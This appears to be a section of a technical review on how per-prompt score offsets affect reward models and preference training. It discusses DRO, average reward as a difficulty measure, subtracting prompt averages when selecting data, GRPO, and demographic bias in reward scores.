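Suppose the checks show a substantial prompt effect, and the developer has only one or two responses to each prompt but can generate more. She can sample several reference responses to each prompt from a model of her choice, score them, and subtract their average from the original response's score. This removes any prompt offset, because the offset adds the same amount to the original and reference scores. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the estimated prompt effect is about 1 with one reference and about 0.29 with twelve. The adjusted score measures how much better the response is than the reference model's usual attempt, so it depends on which reference model she chooses.

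If the data are ratings that she can't collect again, she can fit an intercept, a separate constant for each prompt. This needs many ratings per prompt. With one rating, the intercept fits it perfectly and leaves nothing to learn about the response, and with two it doubled the estimated quality gap in an earlier example. A common compromise pulls each prompt's estimate toward the overall average, keeping only a fraction

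$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(q)/n}$$

of its distance from that average. If prompts and responses vary equally, this is 2/3 with two ratings and 0.92 with twelve. With two ratings, then, subtracting the estimate leaves about a third of the prompt effect in place, as an annotator with $k=2/3$ would, and adds some noise.

Both methods treat each prompt on its own. A network that reads the prompt and predicts the effect can borrow from similar prompts, so it can work with one rating each. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train such a network together with the language model. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), learns from single ratings such as a thumbs up or down. It starts from the equation behind DPO and, instead of canceling the term that depends only on the prompt,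 gives it a name, $V(x)$, and learns it:

$$r(x,y)-V(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$V(x)$ is the $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the earlier section. Training adjusts the language model $\pi$ and the value function $V$ separately to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. Richemond and colleagues prove that the only perfect solution is the best possible language model with the correct $V$, if the data cover the same responses as the reference model.

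In the running example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives careful and sloppy responses equally often, $V$ is 2.43 for the easy prompt and −0.57 for the hard one. The difference is 3 points, as expected. The careful response scores 0.57 above $V$ on both prompts, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

Richemond and colleagues contrast this with KTO, which they say assumes that $Z$ is the same for every prompt in a training batch. Forcing DRO to use one constant $V$ in the example illustrates the possible effect of such an assumption. The best model it can learn then gives the careful response 74% of the time on the easy prompt and 98% on the hard one. KTO has a different loss, so its errors may be larger or smaller.

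In ordinary reinforcement learning, an inaccurate baseline doesn't bias the result, because the model generates its own responses and the errors the baseline adds to the updates cancel on average. DRO learns from stored responses that another model may have written, so these errors don't cancel, and an inaccurate baseline $V$ biases the result.

DRO outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Since the two methods differ in more than the value function, we can't credit the whole improvement to $V$. The value function also has the same limitation as the prompt-only classifier. If users take their hardest problems to the better model and the prompt text doesn't indicate which problems those are, $V$ can't correct for the difference in difficulty.

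### Average reward as a measure of difficulty

Some researchers call a prompt hard if a model's responses to it get low scores, without further statistical analysis. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled responses to about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a public reward model, and ranked the prompts by average reward.

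They conclude that ten samples per prompt are enough because the distribution of averages looks much the same with twenty. They cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05, but a small p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ. Even similar distributions wouldn't show that ten samples are enough, since the ranking of prompts could change without changing the overall distribution. The conclusion is probably still right. For the same reward model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found between-prompt shares of 0.45 and 0.65 on their two datasets. At those shares, two separate averages of ten responses per prompt would correlate at 0.89 to 0.95.

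However, a stable average reward doesn't necessarily measure a prompt's difficulty. The reward model was trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and this training doesn't determine the offset the model adds to the reward of every response to that prompt, so averaging over ten thousand samples would only estimate an arbitrary offset very precisely.

Xiao and colleagues report that the prompt rankings for two language models correlate at 0.68, and that the hardest quarters of the two rankings share more than 9,000 prompts, when chance would give about 3,800. This agreement can't rule out arbitrary offsets, because if one reward model scores both language models, it adds the same offset for both on a given prompt, and the rankings will agree even if the offsets are meaningless.

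Agreement between different reward models is better evidence, because arbitrary offsets would be unlikely to match. Xiao and colleagues found that two reward models with different losses and training data assessed difficulty similarly. But the models could still share a bias. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared 17 reward models and judges on single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, and all 17 gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, and for 10 of the 17 the gap was larger than the human one by a statistically clear margin.

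A prompt's average reward did predict how useful the prompt was for training. Xiao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained language models on these pairs with DPO. They compared models trained on the hardest quarter of prompts with models trained on an equal number of the other prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions.

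| Language model | Before training | Trained on hardest quarter | Trained on easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (before preference training) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, so offsets could affect only which prompts landed in which group. If average rewards reflected only arbitrary offsets, the two groups should have been equally useful for all three models. They weren't for the first two, and both of those models did slightly better when trained without the hardest quarter than when trained on everything. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can handle prompts that a weaker one can't, which would explain the third row.

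But low-reward prompts could also be ambiguous, badly written, or likely to be refused, and any of these might make them poor training material. For tasks with checkable answers, the share of responses that pass is a much cleaner measure of difficulty.

### Subtracting the prompt effect from a selected dataset

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether subtracting each prompt's average score before pooling responses from many prompts improves selection, as one might expect if offsets are unconstrained. Using 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, they scored all 1,512 responses with a reward model, kept the top 30%, and averaged the human ratings of those. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, sampled from two small language models.

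Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Selecting by the six reward models' raw scores gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33. Subtraction lowered the average for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it did not change any ranking within a prompt.

The largest loss in average rating, 0.33 points, was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Subtraction replaced half of the selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65. Since only half of the selection changed, the overall average fell by half of that 0.66-point difference. Subtraction had shifted the selection from prompts with well-rated responses to prompts with poorly rated ones.

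An automated check gave the same result. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, subtraction lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. The prompt matters so much here because the choice of response made no difference on half of the 541 prompts. All six responses passed on 218 prompts, and none passed on 54. On a third dataset, of news summaries, five of the six models did worse after subtraction, two of them only slightly.

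Some of the loss comes from the method. The reference responses were two to three times as long as the rated ones, so they may not represent what is normal for this pool. References from a third language model generally caused a smaller loss. Averaging only a few responses also adds noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the other rated responses to the same prompt as references, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one reference and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. They estimate that the loss would still be 0.10 to 0.17 with unlimited references.

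They also tried subtracting only part of the average, choosing the best fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in eleven of twelve trials and 10% in the other. Formulas that weighted the prompt average separately were not clearly better than the raw scores.

This success is surprising because training on same-prompt pairs doesn't determine a reward model's offset for each prompt. Three of the six reward models learned only from such pairs, and two of those three lost the most when the prompt averages were removed, so their offsets must have been informative. To measure this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared a reward model's average for half of a prompt's responses with the human average for the other half. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.31. Human averages for the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models' averages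 were not much worse than human ones at predicting the human average for the other half.

Unlike the six other models, WildReward (Peng et al., 2026) was trained to make scores comparable across prompts. It learns from signs of satisfaction in users' real conversations. In this test it selected a set averaging 3.24 and lost 0.17 points under subtraction, both within the range of the other models. Training for comparability may help elsewhere, but it brought no visible advantage here.

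### Training on each prompt's average

One can also ask whether a reward model selects better if it learns the prompts' averages deliberately. Suppose a prompt has several rated responses and the reward model tries to predict each rating. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\underbrace{\text{variance of the errors within the prompt}}_{\text{differences between responses}}+\underbrace{(\text{average score}-\text{average rating})^2}_{\text{level of the prompt}}$$

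Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models on both parts, on the first part alone, and on both parts with the average ratings shuffled among prompts. They repeated the comparison for groups of four responses from HelpSteer and for pairs from HelpSteer2. The table gives the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

| Target for the prompt's level | Trained on HelpSteer: rating of selected set | Same-prompt accuracy | Trained on HelpSteer2: rating of selected set | Same-prompt accuracy |
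|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.22 | 68.1% |
| Shuffled average | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.14 | 66.4% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.16 | 65.0% |

Learning the correct averages improved the selected set in both experiments, in all five runs, and at a smaller model size. The gain on HelpSteer, about 0.12 points, is modest but real, given that random selection would give 2.85.

Reward model benchmarks usually report accuracy on same-prompt pairs. In the first experiment, a developer who used that figure to choose a model for filtering a dataset would have chosen the wrong one. The model with no target for the level was the most accurate, at 76.1%, but it selected a worse set than the model at 75.3%. The first model is still the better choice for best-of-n.

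In the second experiment, the model with no target for the level was the least accurate of the three, at 65.0%. This may contradict the first experiment less than it seems to, because the models were trained on HelpSteer2 and the table shows their accuracy on HelpSteer responses. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model with no target was the most accurate of the three, as in the first experiment, at 77% against 74% for the model with correct averages. Learning the level may slightly reduce accuracy on familiar data and improve it on unfamiliar data, but two experiments are weak evidence for that.

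Averages helped on HelpSteer2 even though its ratings have practically no prompt effect. Even if all prompts are equally easy, some pairs happen to contain two good responses and others two bad ones, and a model trained only on rating differences within pairs never learns that the first kind of pair is better. A pair's average therefore reflects response quality as well as the prompt, which is another reason why subtracting an average estimated from few responses discards useful information.

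It is still unknown whether a better-rated selection leads to a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtraction. Judges showed no preference between the two. They barely preferred either to the starting model, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

### Which uses depend on the offset

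The right treatment of the prompt effect follows from what the developer compares.

| Use of the scores | Effect of adding a constant to all scores for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None |
| Group-relative reinforcement learning | None |
| Comparing two language models on the same prompts | None |
| Comparing averages over different prompts | Can change the result |
| Keeping the top 30% of a pool | Can change the result |
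| Accepting everything above a fixed score | Can change the result |

Group-relative reinforcement learning, best known in the form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In the running example, the careful response gets +1 and the sloppy one −1 on both prompts. Estimating the prompt effect is unnecessary here because the algorithm removes it.

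A fixed threshold is at the other extreme. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. It kept 26% to 35% on the other half, depending on the reward model, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. HelpSteer2's responses may well be better, but a developer who expected to keep 30% would keep far more.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts, in 20 different assignments, and ranked the models by average reward. For some reward models the ranking never changed, but for one it differed from the ranking on all prompts in 12 of the 20 assignments. Subtracting reference averages did not clearly improve agreement with a large AI judge, although it should help most when comparing averages over different prompts. With only five language models, a moderate benefit could have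 gone unnoticed. Giving every language model the same prompts avoids the problem entirely.

Even for pooled selection, a high average rating may not be the goal. Selecting by raw score favors prompts that already get good answers. A developer who wants her model to improve on hard prompts may prefer to keep the best responses to each of them and accept a lower average. The benefit may depend on the model. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, weaker models learned less from hard prompts than from easier ones, while the strongest learned about as much from both.

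A prompt effect can also be an unwanted bias. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that call for the same answer and differ only in whether they describe a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They then scored the same response under both prompts. On average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the response 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.24 points higher when it described a man rather than a woman. Because the task and the response were the same, difficulty and quality can't explain these differences.

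Most of the difference is a constant offset, which GRPO cancels. Filtering a dataset by raw score would not cancel it, and would tend to drop more responses to the prompts about women and Black people. But part of the difference depends on the response. Responses that a language model had written for the white version scored 0.33 points higher under the white version than under the Black version, while those written for the Black version scored only 0.15 points higher under the white version. Half of the gap between these two figures, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for a response scored under its own prompt. For gender the bonus is about 0.15. The bonus varies among responses to one prompt, so it belongs to $q$, and subtracting prompt averages doesn't remove it. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made the responses to the two versions diverge.

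Their remedy is to compare responses to two versions of a prompt under the same version. They take the responses to one version, swap words such as "he" and "she", and score them under the other version alongside the responses written for it. The offset then cancels, and any remaining gap reflects the responses. Training the language model to shrink that gap slowed the drift but didn't stop it. The method works because the two prompts are nearly identical, whereas changing a few pronouns can't make a response about chili recipes fit a prompt about a scratching dog.
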